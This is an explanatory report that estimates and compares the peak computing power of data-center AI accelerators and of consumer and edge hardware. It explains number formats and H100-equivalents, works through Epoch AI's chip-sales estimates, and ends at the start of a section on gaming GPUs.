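# How much computing power is in consumer and edge devices compared with data-center AI accelerators

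## What is counted, and how the number format changes the result

Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, which many kinds of chips can do. Companies that train and run large AI models use data-center accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100 and B200, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium, installed in racks by the thousand. The graphics processor (GPU) in a gaming PC or console can do the same arithmetic, as can the neural processing unit (NPU) in a recent phone or laptop and the driving computer in a car. Each of these consumer and edge devices is usually much slower than an accelerator, but there are billions of them, so it is not obvious which group has more computing power in total.

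Every estimate of either stock uses the same sum:

$$C = \sum_i N_i \times P_i$$

The total computing power is $C = \sum_i N_i P_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of devices of type $i$ in use and $P_i$ is the peak throughput of one such device. Engineers give throughput in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) when the numbers have fractional parts. For phone, laptop and car chips they more often use TOPS (trillions of operations per second), usually on 8-bit whole numbers. One teraFLOP/s is also a trillion operations per second, but the operations are usually of a different kind. Estimates of $C$ differ because people count devices differently, and because a single chip can have half a dozen defensible values of $P$, the highest more than thirty times the lowest.

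### Which devices, and how many

The main public tally of data-center AI chips is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. It covers dedicated accelerators from the largest designers, including NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It excludes NVIDIA's gaming GPUs, although some AI practitioners use them, and the chips NVIDIA sells for self-driving cars. This report uses the same dividing line. It counts gaming cards, consoles, phones, tablets, laptops, vehicles and embedded devices as consumer and edge hardware, and leaves ordinary server processors out of both categories. Products are sorted by type rather than location, so a gaming card in a rented server still counts as consumer hardware. A few products fit this scheme badly. For example, Epoch AI records a count of zero for NVIDIA's L40, a lower-grade data-center card, because there is little information about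 its sales.

Shipments are the devices sold in a period, while the installed base is the devices in use at a given date. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, so its total includes some that are not yet running, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. For accelerators, this changes the total only slightly because the stock has grown so fast. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity had always grown at that rate, chips more than two years old would make up only about 15% of all capacity ever delivered (1 ÷ 2.6²), and chips more than four years old about 2%. Epoch AI estimates that a typical accelerator probably lasts three to six years, so retired chips should account for little of the total.

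If sales of a consumer device are roughly flat and each one lasts five years, adding up ten years of shipments gives twice the true installed base. Estimating consumer computing power therefore requires either an assumed device lifetime or a direct count of active devices.

An estimate of consumer computing power also needs a throughput figure that reflects the hardware people own, which is mostly not the newest model. The RTX 3060, a mid-range NVIDIA card from 2021, was still among the most common cards in the April 2026 user survey of the game platform Steam, according to TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* (2026). By June the RTX 4060 Laptop GPU, also a mid-range part, had taken first place, according to Retro Handhelds (2026). Multiplying the number of RTX 3060s by the 8-bit rate of an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's 2025 flagship, would overstate their combined throughput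 eightfold.

### Where a peak figure comes from

A chip's peak throughput is its number of arithmetic units, multiplied by the operations each completes per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. The RTX 3060 has 3,584 ordinary graphics cores and a boost clock of 1,777 MHz, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 3060 Review*. Each core can finish one multiplication and one addition per tick, which counts as two operations, so the peak is 3,584 × 2 × 1.777 billion, or 12.7 teraFLOP/s. For the H100, Lockwood lists 16,896 such cores and a clock of 1.98 GHz for high-precision work. That gives 66.9 teraFLOP/s, which matches the 67 on NVIDIA's specification sheet.

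The check is worth doing because manufacturers' tables sometimes disagree. NVIDIA rates the RTX 3080 at 29.8 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic in its whitepaper on the RTX 30 generation, but at 34.1 in a later document on the RTX 50 generation. Both documents list 8,704 cores and a boost clock of 1.71 GHz for the card, which work out to 29.8 teraFLOP/s.

A chip reaches its peak figure only if every arithmetic unit has work on every clock cycle and the chip holds its boost clock. Sustained rates are lower, often because the units wait for data. This has become more of a problem with recent models. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) note in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* that generative AI has shifted work towards multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which demands high memory bandwidth. Peak and useful output can also grow at different rates within the data center.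 Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, which is running models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The reasons for still using nominal peak performance are mostly practical. Manufacturers publish some peak figure for most chips on both sides, while comparable measurements of sustained work across phones, consoles and accelerators barely exist. But the nominal total is much larger than the computing power someone could gather for an AI task. An RTX 3060 has 12 GB of memory and reads it at 360 GB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s for an H100, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links between accelerators. Phones also run on batteries, and owners switch their devices off or use them for other things.

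### Formats, matrix units and sparsity

The number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three digits. BF16 also uses 16 bits but gives up some precision to cover a much wider range. INT8 uses eight bits to store one of 256 whole numbers, which software then multiplies by a scaling factor. FP8 also uses eight bits but splits them between an exponent and a fraction. NVIDIA (2022) introduced two versions of FP8 with the H100, one with more range and one with more precision.

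FP4 has only sixteen possible bit patterns, too few to cover a network's values on their own, so each block of neighboring numbers shares a scaling factor. According to Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, NVIDIA's own FP4 format uses blocks of 16 and an open standard uses blocks of 32. Including the scaling factors, the two formats take up about 4.5 and 4.25 bits per number, respectively.

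Numbers with fewer bits need less memory and smaller circuits, and halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second. According to NVIDIA, moving from FP16 to FP8 on the H100 halves storage and doubles throughput.

The type of circuit makes a bigger difference. Ordinary graphics cores process numbers one element at a time. Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply and sum small blocks of numbers in one instruction, according to NVIDIA's account of how the design has evolved. In NVIDIA's preliminary H100 figures, FP16 runs at 120 teraFLOP/s on the ordinary cores and 1,000 on the matrix units. An FP16 rating for that chip is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about eight unless it specifies the circuit.

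Counting sparsity doubles the figure again. NVIDIA's recent matrix units can skip half of the multiplications if two numbers in every group of four in a model are zero. A dense figure counts only the operations the chip carries out, while a sparse figure also counts the skipped ones. A model has to be pruned into this pattern to benefit, so the dense figure is the safer basis for comparison.

Marketing material tends to quote the sparse figure. NVIDIA's H100 specification sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of the Tübingen computing center that runs these chips, explains that the starred values are with sparsity and that the values without it are half as large. Because 1,979 is both the H100's sparse FP16 rate and its dense 8-bit rate, it is easy to copy the number for the wrong format.

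The same problem is worse for gaming cards. The RTX 3060 launch announcement, reproduced in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Introduces GeForce RTX 3060*, advertised "101 tensor-TFLOPs" and did not mention sparsity in its list of specifications. The card's dense FP16 rate is 50.95 TFLOPS, according to HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Full Specs*. That listing leads with a peak of 407.6 TOPS, which is the sparse rate for 4-bit integers and 32 times the card's FP32 rate.

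NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS". Its own table shows that this figure is for sparse FP4 and that the dense 8-bit rate is 838. One RTX 5090 appears to equal 1.7 H100s if the advertised figure is compared with the H100's dense 8-bit rate, but only 0.42 if the dense 8-bit rate is used for both. Changes in number format also account for part of the apparent progress between generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared the RTX 5090 with its predecessor in FP8 and found a gain of only 27%.

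A matrix unit adds up a long run of products and can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits, a detail that specification sheets often omit. The 32-bit total loses less to rounding, and NVIDIA describes it as the mode its first tensor cores offered for training. On GeForce cards, NVIDIA's gaming line, it halves the rate. The RTX 3080 drops from 119 to 59.5 teraFLOP/s in FP16, while the RTX A6000, a workstation card with the same GA102 chip, has a rate of 154.8 in both modes, according to NVIDIA. For a gaming card, the full figure is often fair when running a finished model, but the halved figure is closer for training.

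Adding TOPS to FLOP/s does not give a meaningful total. A phone's 60 TOPS of 8-bit operations and a console's 10 teraFLOP/s of 32-bit operations cannot be summed to 70, because an 8-bit multiplication takes far less circuitry than a 32-bit one. A single chip's ratings in different formats cannot be added either, because they describe largely the same silicon used in different ways. A valid total has to express every device's performance in a single format, or as a ratio to a reference chip's performance in the same format.

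### One H100 in gaming cards and phones

The H100 is rated at 67 trillion operations per second in FP32 on ordinary cores, 989 trillion in dense FP16 on matrix units, and 1,979 trillion in dense 8-bit arithmetic (FP8 or INT8). For the RTX 3060, HMC-Tech lists 12.74, 50.95 and 101.9 trillion in the same three formats.

Phone chips are harder to assess because their makers publish less. For example, Samsung's recent Exynos 2600 has an NPU with 32K multiply-add units, according to Phone Finder's *Samsung Exynos 2600*. If each unit processes one pair of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, the NPU peaks at about 66 TOPS at an assumed 1 GHz, or about 85 TOPS at 1.3 GHz. These estimates rely on a source with little detail and are good to within a factor of two or so.

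HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture GPUs List* puts the mobile-class chip in Nintendo's Switch 2 handheld console at 3.1 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and 99 TOPS in sparse 4-bit integers. Halving the 99 TOPS once for sparsity and once for the move from 4-bit to 8-bit integers gives about 25 TOPS in dense INT8. Halving again gives about 12 teraFLOP/s in dense FP16.

The table shows how many of each chip it takes to match one H100. The ratios are calculations from the figures above.

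| Format | H100, trillions of operations per second | RTX 3060s per H100 | Switch 2 chips per H100 | Exynos 2600 NPUs per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 5.3 | 22 | no figure |
| FP16, matrix units, dense | 989 | 19 | 80 | no figure |
| FP16, matrix units, dense, 32-bit running total | 989 | 39 | no figure | no figure |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 19 | 80 | about 30 |

An H100 equals about five RTX 3060s or about thirty-nine, depending on the row. The H100 has 4.7 times as many ordinary cores as the RTX 3060 and 4.7 times as many matrix units (528 against 112). The ordinary cores are much alike on both chips, but each H100 matrix unit does 1,024 FP16 operations per clock tick, against 256 on the RTX 3060. These figures come from dividing each chip's FP16 rate by its unit count and clock speed. This fourfold difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between the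 FP32 row and the dense FP16 row.

Faster gaming cards can exceed the H100 in FP32. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090, its 2022 flagship gaming card, at 82.6 teraFLOP/s in that format, but it takes three RTX 4090s to match one H100 in dense 8-bit arithmetic.

The number format also affects fleet totals. In FP32, a hypothetical fleet of 100 million RTX 3060s would total about 1,270 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s) and 10 million H100s would total 670, making the consumer fleet almost twice as large. In dense 8-bit arithmetic, the gaming cards would reach about 10,200 exa-operations per second and the accelerators 19,800, making the data-center fleet almost twice as large. Two estimates may therefore use the same device counts and still disagree about whether most of the world's computing power is in consumer hardware or in data centers.

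The 8-bit comparison is a better guide for AI than the FP32 one, because FP32 on ordinary cores leaves out the circuits that do most AI arithmetic. Reuther and colleagues, whose survey covers chips from below one watt to whole data-center systems, similarly usually plot each chip's INT8 or 16-bit rate, because most accelerators give their best inference performance in those formats. Practically every GPU has an FP32 rating, though, including older ones without matrix units, which is probably why calculations about consumer hardware use it so often.

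### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI quotes totals in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than exaFLOP/s. It divides a chip's peak throughput by that of one H100 in the same number format, then multiplies by the number of chips. The reference is the H100 SXM, the fastest of the ordinary H100 versions, which reaches 3,958 teraFLOP/s in sparse FP8. The slower plug-in card version reaches 3,026 teraFLOP/s, so it counts as 0.76 H100e.

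The number format used to calculate H100 equivalents (H100e) has changed. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of how many accelerators the large technology companies owned used FP16 on matrix units, with the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s. For part of Google's fleet, Epoch AI used electrical power instead, converting a report of more than one gigawatt of TPUs into about 650,000 H100e. Its later series use dense 8-bit rates. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses these rates to put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's rate as 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP8. Epoch AI says it chose 8-bit formats because they are now widely used for inference, and for training at the major AI companies.

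For most chips, switching from FP16 to 8-bit arithmetic makes no difference to the result. NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, has dense rates of 312 in FP16 and 624 in INT8, and counts as 0.32 H100e either way. But a chip that ran both formats at the same rate would lose half its H100e in the move from the older series to the newer ones, so the older and newer series are best joined with some care.

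In the 8-bit unit, a Trainium2 chip equals 0.66 H100 equivalents (H100e), calculated as 1,299 ÷ 1,979. A TPUv7 equals about 2.3, and each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems equals 2.53. Epoch AI does not count consumer chips, but the same division gives 0.05 H100e for an RTX 3060, 0.42 for an RTX 5090, and roughly 0.03 for the Exynos 2600's NPU.

The H100 has no FP4 mode, so there is no H100 FP4 rate to divide by, and the 8-bit unit leaves out the extra speed newer chips gain from FP4. Lynskey puts the dense FP4 rate of a B200 at about 9,000 teraFLOP/s, twice its FP8 rate. Counting each chip at its fastest format would raise a B200 from 2.3 H100s to about 4.5, and an RTX 5090 from 0.42 to 0.85.

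Counting in FP4 would not change the ratio between those two chips, since the figures for both would double. The RTX 3060 and RTX 4090 have no FP4 mode, so their figures would stay the same. Older accelerators would not gain either, but accelerators a few years old are a small part of the data-center total, while old cards are a large part of the gaming total. An FP4 count would therefore shift the balance further towards data centers than the 8-bit count does.

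## Installed data-center accelerators

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold data-center accelerators with a combined peak throughput equal to that of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of September 2026, the total was probably a little over 40 million, based on the calculation below. Few chip designers publish their sales by model, so both figures are mostly estimated from revenue.

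### From NVIDIA's revenue to a chip count

NVIDIA supplies about two thirds of the capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts its estimate for NVIDIA chips from the compute revenue that the company reports each quarter, which is its data-center revenue without networking equipment such as switches and cables. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 (roughly February 2022 to January 2023) to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

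The next step is to divide each quarter's revenue among chip models. NVIDIA does not publish a regular breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal in their earnings commentary. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion, about a third of data-center revenue. The next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, and most of the rest came from Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200.

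Prices are the weakest input, because large buyers negotiate them privately. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each model: $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100, $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 bought in 2023, and $33,000 to $42,000 for each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system. NVIDIA also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this.

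Revenue divided by price gives the number of chips. Fiscal 2023 is an easy year to follow because the A100 still brought in most of the money:

1. If 97% of the $11.3 billion came from hardware, about $11.0 billion is left to divide among chips.
2. The quarterly table published by Epoch AI implies that NVIDIA shipped about 57,000 H100s in that fiscal year. At just under $30,000 each, they account for $1.7 billion.
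3. The other $9.3 billion, at about $12,200 per chip (the geometric mean of the A100's price range), pays for 760,000 A100s. This includes the A800, a version for the Chinese market.
4. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e, so the A100s add up to about 240,000 H100e. With the H100s, the year's total is about 300,000.

At $15,000 per A100, step 3 would give 620,000 chips, and at $10,000 it would give 930,000. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with prices and revenue shares drawn from their ranges. For one chip model in one quarter, the 90% intervals mostly extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. Adding up many quarters cancels some of the random error, but not the error from a price that is consistently too high or too low.

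### How well the NVIDIA estimate holds up

In late 2025, a slide presented by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. The Blackwell figure counted the two dies in each package as separate GPUs, so it corresponds to 3 million packages. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell packages for the same period.

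The Hopper figure is a less independent check than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had made its chip prices too high. Fixing it would have raised the Hopper count above NVIDIA's number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the count hardly changed. Huang also put total Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, whereas the model attributes about $126 billion to Hopper. Rounding, server parts and sales of other chips may explain the difference, but Epoch AI leaves it unresolved.

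Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it is about 15% too low. Adding 460,000 Blackwell GPUs would add 1.2 million H100e, and removing 300,000 Hoppers would subtract 0.3 million, so the world total at that date would rise by about 5%. The increase would be smaller if the missing Blackwells were mostly the cheaper, slower versions, which Epoch AI thinks is possible.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

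Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, but Broadcom, which supplies them, reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its fiscal 2024. Broadcom executives have said custom accelerators make up about 65–70% of that total, or $8–8.5 billion. Epoch AI subtracts about $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives about $12 billion for 2025.

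To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make, including silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and adds Broadcom's margin. This gives a price of roughly $12,000 for a TPUv7, which costs about $5,000 to make, and $4,100 for a v6e. The mix of TPU models is the biggest unknown, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with analysts and other experts to estimate it. Epoch AI reports that revising the mix and margins in January 2026 raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5% but of their computing capacity by 36%, because the new version assumed that Google moved to faster models sooner.

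Amazon's count now rests on the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI had previously inferred 2.5 million, mostly from satellite images and company statements about two data centers, so an indirect estimate for a single maker can be far off. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or 3–4% of the world total. The number of older Amazon chips is still uncertain (between 200,000 and a million in 2024), but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's throughput. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

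The estimate for AMD relies mainly on the company's statement that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. AMD reports Instinct revenue together with revenue from server processors, so the split in other periods is partly guesswork. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue was between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

The figures for Huawei combine outside analysts' estimates, which disagree. Epoch AI put the 2025 total at about 800,000 Ascend chips, close to the estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000. The lower figure may count only chips made entirely in China. Published speeds for the Ascend chips also vary. The model's estimate for the year is 530,000 H100e. Its interval of 450,000 to 620,000 looks narrow given how widely the outside estimates differ. Disclosures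 by Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, imply sales of about 110,000 data-center chips in 2025. At 0.26 H100e each, these total less than 30,000 H100e.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* also compares the makers' shipments in H100e, for the last quarter of 2025. The shares in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Maker | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Share | Main source of doubt |
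|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% | Average prices |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Mix of TPU models |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Share of data-center revenue |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | Timing of deliveries |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Number of chips and their speed |

Even a 50% error in the estimate for AMD, Amazon or Huawei would change the quarter's total by less than 3%, so the world total is about as reliable as the estimates for NVIDIA and Google.

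### What the count leaves out

Several companies' accelerators are missing, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks they add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most are probably older models that each have a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

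The count also omits accelerators sold before 2022 and includes only NVIDIA and Google chips for 2022 and 2023. These gaps affect the early years much more than the current total.

Epoch AI's model counts no L40 cards, but their sales are part of NVIDIA's compute revenue, so the model attributes that revenue to H100s. One analyst expected $2–3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. At about $30,000 per H100, the model would overcount H100s by 70,000 to 100,000, a small error in a total of 20 million.

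Epoch AI also leaves out NVIDIA's gaming, workstation and car chips, and argues that they are much smaller than the data-center business because close to 90% of NVIDIA's revenue has come from data centers in recent years. Revenue is a poor guide to peak throughput, though, because a dollar of gaming revenue can represent three times as much nominal throughput as a dollar of accelerator revenue. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and counts as 0.42 H100e, or about $4,800 per H100e, while a GB200's GPU costs $37,000, or about $14,600 per H100e.

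### The total since 2022

Three published totals partly measure different things, so the increase from one to the next is not all growth. Epoch AI put the working stock of NVIDIA data-center chips at about 4 million H100e in early 2025. A figure of more than 15 million H100e across five makers came out on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a total of 20 million H100e for chips sold by the end of 2025.

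The last two totals cover periods that end only a few months apart. In the January data, the NVIDIA figures stopped in late October 2025 and the Google figures in early November. Much of the increase from 15 to 20 million H100e comes from adding data for the rest of the fourth quarter, and the remainder comes from revisions to the model, so the increase does not measure purchases between January and May.

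The makers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by then, according to Epoch AI, so the average accelerator sold since 2022 is about as fast as an H100. NVIDIA made about half of those chips.

For 2026, Epoch AI's growth figures imply a total of roughly 42 million H100e by the end of September. There are two ways to reach this number:

- Sales had reached about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives 42 million if the year ended in September 2026.
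- Makers shipped 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, or 26% per quarter. That would mean 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the next three quarters, and again a total of 42 million.

Both estimates use the same database, so their agreement mainly shows that Epoch AI's figures are consistent with each other. Google's shipments are also consistent with them. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, in the third quarter of 2026. This is 22% of the 9.0 million calculated for that quarter, the same as Google's share at the end of 2025. The September total would be about 40 million if additions had grown only twofold per year, and 44 million if they had grown threefold.

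The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with the estimate for Amazon's chips lowered to match the later disclosure. The last row shows the result of the calculation above.

| Date | Total sold since 2022, million H100e | Sold in the latest quarter, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| December 2023 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| December 2024 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| March 2025 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
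| September 2025 | 16 | 3.7 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 4.5 |
| September 2026 | about 42 | about 9 |

### The growth rate

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the number of H100 equivalents sold each quarter from 2022 to 2025 and found that it grew by a factor of 3.3 per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months.

Growth has slowed below this average. Fourth-quarter sales grew about sixfold between 2022 and 2023, as the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. They grew 3.5-fold the following year, but part of that rise comes from AMD, Amazon and Huawei entering the data in 2024, and the increase for NVIDIA and Google alone was 2.9-fold. By the end of 2025, annual growth was about 2.4-fold. The newer estimate of 2.5 times per year since 2024, or doubling every nine months, therefore describes current growth better than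 3.3.

Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA has begun to ship Rubin, Blackwell's successor, but had recognized no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

Installed capacity grows through both higher spending and faster chips. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on accelerators bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Capacity growth can therefore slow between chip generations even while spending keeps rising.

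### Failures, retirement and chips waiting for installation

Unlike the sales database, the earlier estimate of 4 million H100e subtracted failed chips. Epoch AI made that estimate by scaling up a dataset of known AI data centers, which covers around 20% of NVIDIA's sales, to match NVIDIA's data-center revenue. It then assumed that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

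There is little evidence on how long accelerators last. One study of 18,688 GPUs in a supercomputer found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Meta's records from training a large language model on 16,384 H100s imply about nine years. Some of those failures were repairable, so both figures are lower bounds on average chip life. Changing the assumed average life to three or nine years left the total between 3 and 4 million H100e.

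The newer totals are even less sensitive to scrapped chips. If owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower.

The delay between sale and operation reduces the total far more. A buyer has to install new chips in servers, connect them and supply them with power, and NVIDIA may record a sale before a cloud company receives the hardware. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late that year, it took only weeks. Epoch AI assumes a delay of several months when it estimates how much computing power OpenAI uses.

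If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which is Epoch AI's reference case, those running at the end of 2025 are the ones sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. With a delay of two quarters, the total is about 12 million. The delay makes a large difference because sales are growing fast, with a fifth of all computing power sold by the end of 2025 sold in the last three months of that year. In the September 2026 calculation, 42 million H100e have been sold, of which about 33 million are in operation if the delay is one quarter and about 26 million if it is two.

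The operating total is fairer to compare with consumer devices, because people start using a phone or console soon after they buy it. It is also less certain. The sold total is probably accurate to within 10–20%, while the choice between a one-quarter and a two-quarter lag from sale to operation alone changes the operating total by 25%.

### The AI 2027 estimate

The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development by the AI Futures Project, put the world's stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2025 was 4 million. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

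By the end of March 2025, chip makers had sold about 9.3 million H100e, 6.4 million from NVIDIA and 2.9 million from others, according to the quarterly sales data. The older estimate of 4 million excludes the other makers, which explains about half of the gap. Most of the rest comes from Blackwell chips. NVIDIA had sold 1.8 million H100e of them by then, but none appeared in the dataset of working data centers behind the older estimate.

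According to Epoch AI's sales data, TPUs sold from late 2022 to March 2025 come to 1.4 million H100e, about a fifth of NVIDIA's total. Epoch AI had earlier cautioned that TPUs might provide as much computing power as NVIDIA's chips, but the sales data do not support this.

The *AI 2027* figure is within 10% of Epoch AI's later count of chips sold, but it looks too high as an estimate of chips in operation. Assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 6.7 million H100e were running in March 2025.

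### The total in each number format

Twenty million H100e, each performing 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, total about 40,000 exa-operations per second. Nearly all recent accelerators run FP16 at half their 8-bit rate, so the FP16 total is about 20,000 exaFLOP/s. A few older chips, such as Google's TPU v4, run both formats at the same speed, but they make up less than 1% of the capacity.

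Estimating the total FP32 throughput of ordinary cores requires counting each chip model separately, because newer accelerators have improved much less in FP32 than in 8-bit formats. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 19.5 teraFLOP/s in FP32, the H100 at 67, and each GPU in a GB200 system at about 80. From the H100 to the GB200, FP32 throughput per GPU rose by 19%, while 8-bit throughput rose by 153%.

The chip counts below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. For Blackwell in the fourth quarter of 2025, the count is based on Epoch AI's spending figures of $15.5 billion on GB200s, at $37,000 per GPU, and $32.0 billion on GB300s, at $43,000 per GPU, which gives 1.16 million chips.

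| Chips sold by the end of 2025 | Units, millions | FP32 per chip, teraFLOP/s | Total, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 20 |
| H100, H200, H800 | 4.4 | 67 | 296 |
| H20 (reduced version for China) | 1.5 | 44 | 66 |
| Blackwell | 3.4 | 80 | 274 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.9 | about 150 | 133 |

These chips add up to about 790 exaFLOP/s. The remaining 5.6 million H100e, mostly TPUs, Trainium and Ascend chips, have no comparable rating for ordinary cores. The world total would be about 790 exaFLOP/s if they contributed nothing, and about 1,060 if they had as much FP32 throughput per H100e as NVIDIA's chips. Multiplying all 20 million H100e by the H100's 67 teraFLOP/s would give 1,340 exaFLOP/s, which is too high under either assumption.

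The September 2026 column below assumes that the makers' shares have stayed the same and that NVIDIA's 2026 sales were all Blackwell.

| Format | Sold by end of 2025, exa-operations per second | Sold by September 2026, exa-operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, dense | 40,000 | 83,000 |
| FP16, matrix units, dense | 20,000 | 42,000 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 800–1,100 | 1,300–1,800 |

The 8-bit and FP16 figures should be 20–40% lower for chips in operation at the end of 2025. The FP32 figure would fall somewhat less, because the chips still waiting to be installed were mostly new models with low FP32 throughput relative to their 8-bit throughput.

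## Gaming graphics cards and consoles

The gaming PCs and consoles in use in September 2026 had a combined peak throughput of roughly 7,000 exaFLOP/s in FP32, about four to five times that of all the data-center accelerators sold by then. Their combined peak in dense FP16 on matrix units was about 22,000 exaFLOP/s, roughly half the accelerators' total. Both figures are calculated from shipments, a survey of gamers' hardware and makers' specifications. The low cases below are about a third smaller, and the high cases about a quarter larger.

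### Why the biggest GPU counts are misleading

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, publishes the most widely quoted counts of PC graphics chips. Its *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) put PC GPU shipments at 76.6 million in the third quarter of 2025. Makers shipped only 12.0 million desktop graphics cards that quarter, according to *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025).

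Integrated graphics account for most of the difference. 3DTested's *More than 251 million GPUs shipped in 2024, according to new research* (2025) explains that virtually all desktop and laptop processors contain a small GPU. The larger total therefore mostly follows processor sales, which were 65.0 million that quarter. A gaming PC with a separate card usually counts as two GPUs.

The firm's forecasts of the installed base have the same problem. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, it forecast 2.995 billion PC GPUs in use by 2029. It had earlier forecast 2.8 billion by 2028 but only 130 million desktop cards, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Dominates AIB GPU Market With 92% Share In Q1 2025* (2025). The forecasts also change a lot. In early 2024 the firm expected 5 billion GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Wccftech's *GPU Market Sees 6% Increase In Shipments* (2024).

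About 300 million GPUs ship each year, so 3 billion is ten years of shipments. Multiplying 3 billion by the 12.7 teraFLOP/s of an RTX 3060 would give 38,000 exaFLOP/s, more than five times this report's estimate for all gaming cards and consoles. Integrated GPUs are usually much slower than an RTX 3060, and their throughput belongs with that of the laptops and office PCs that contain them.

### Yearly shipments of discrete GPUs

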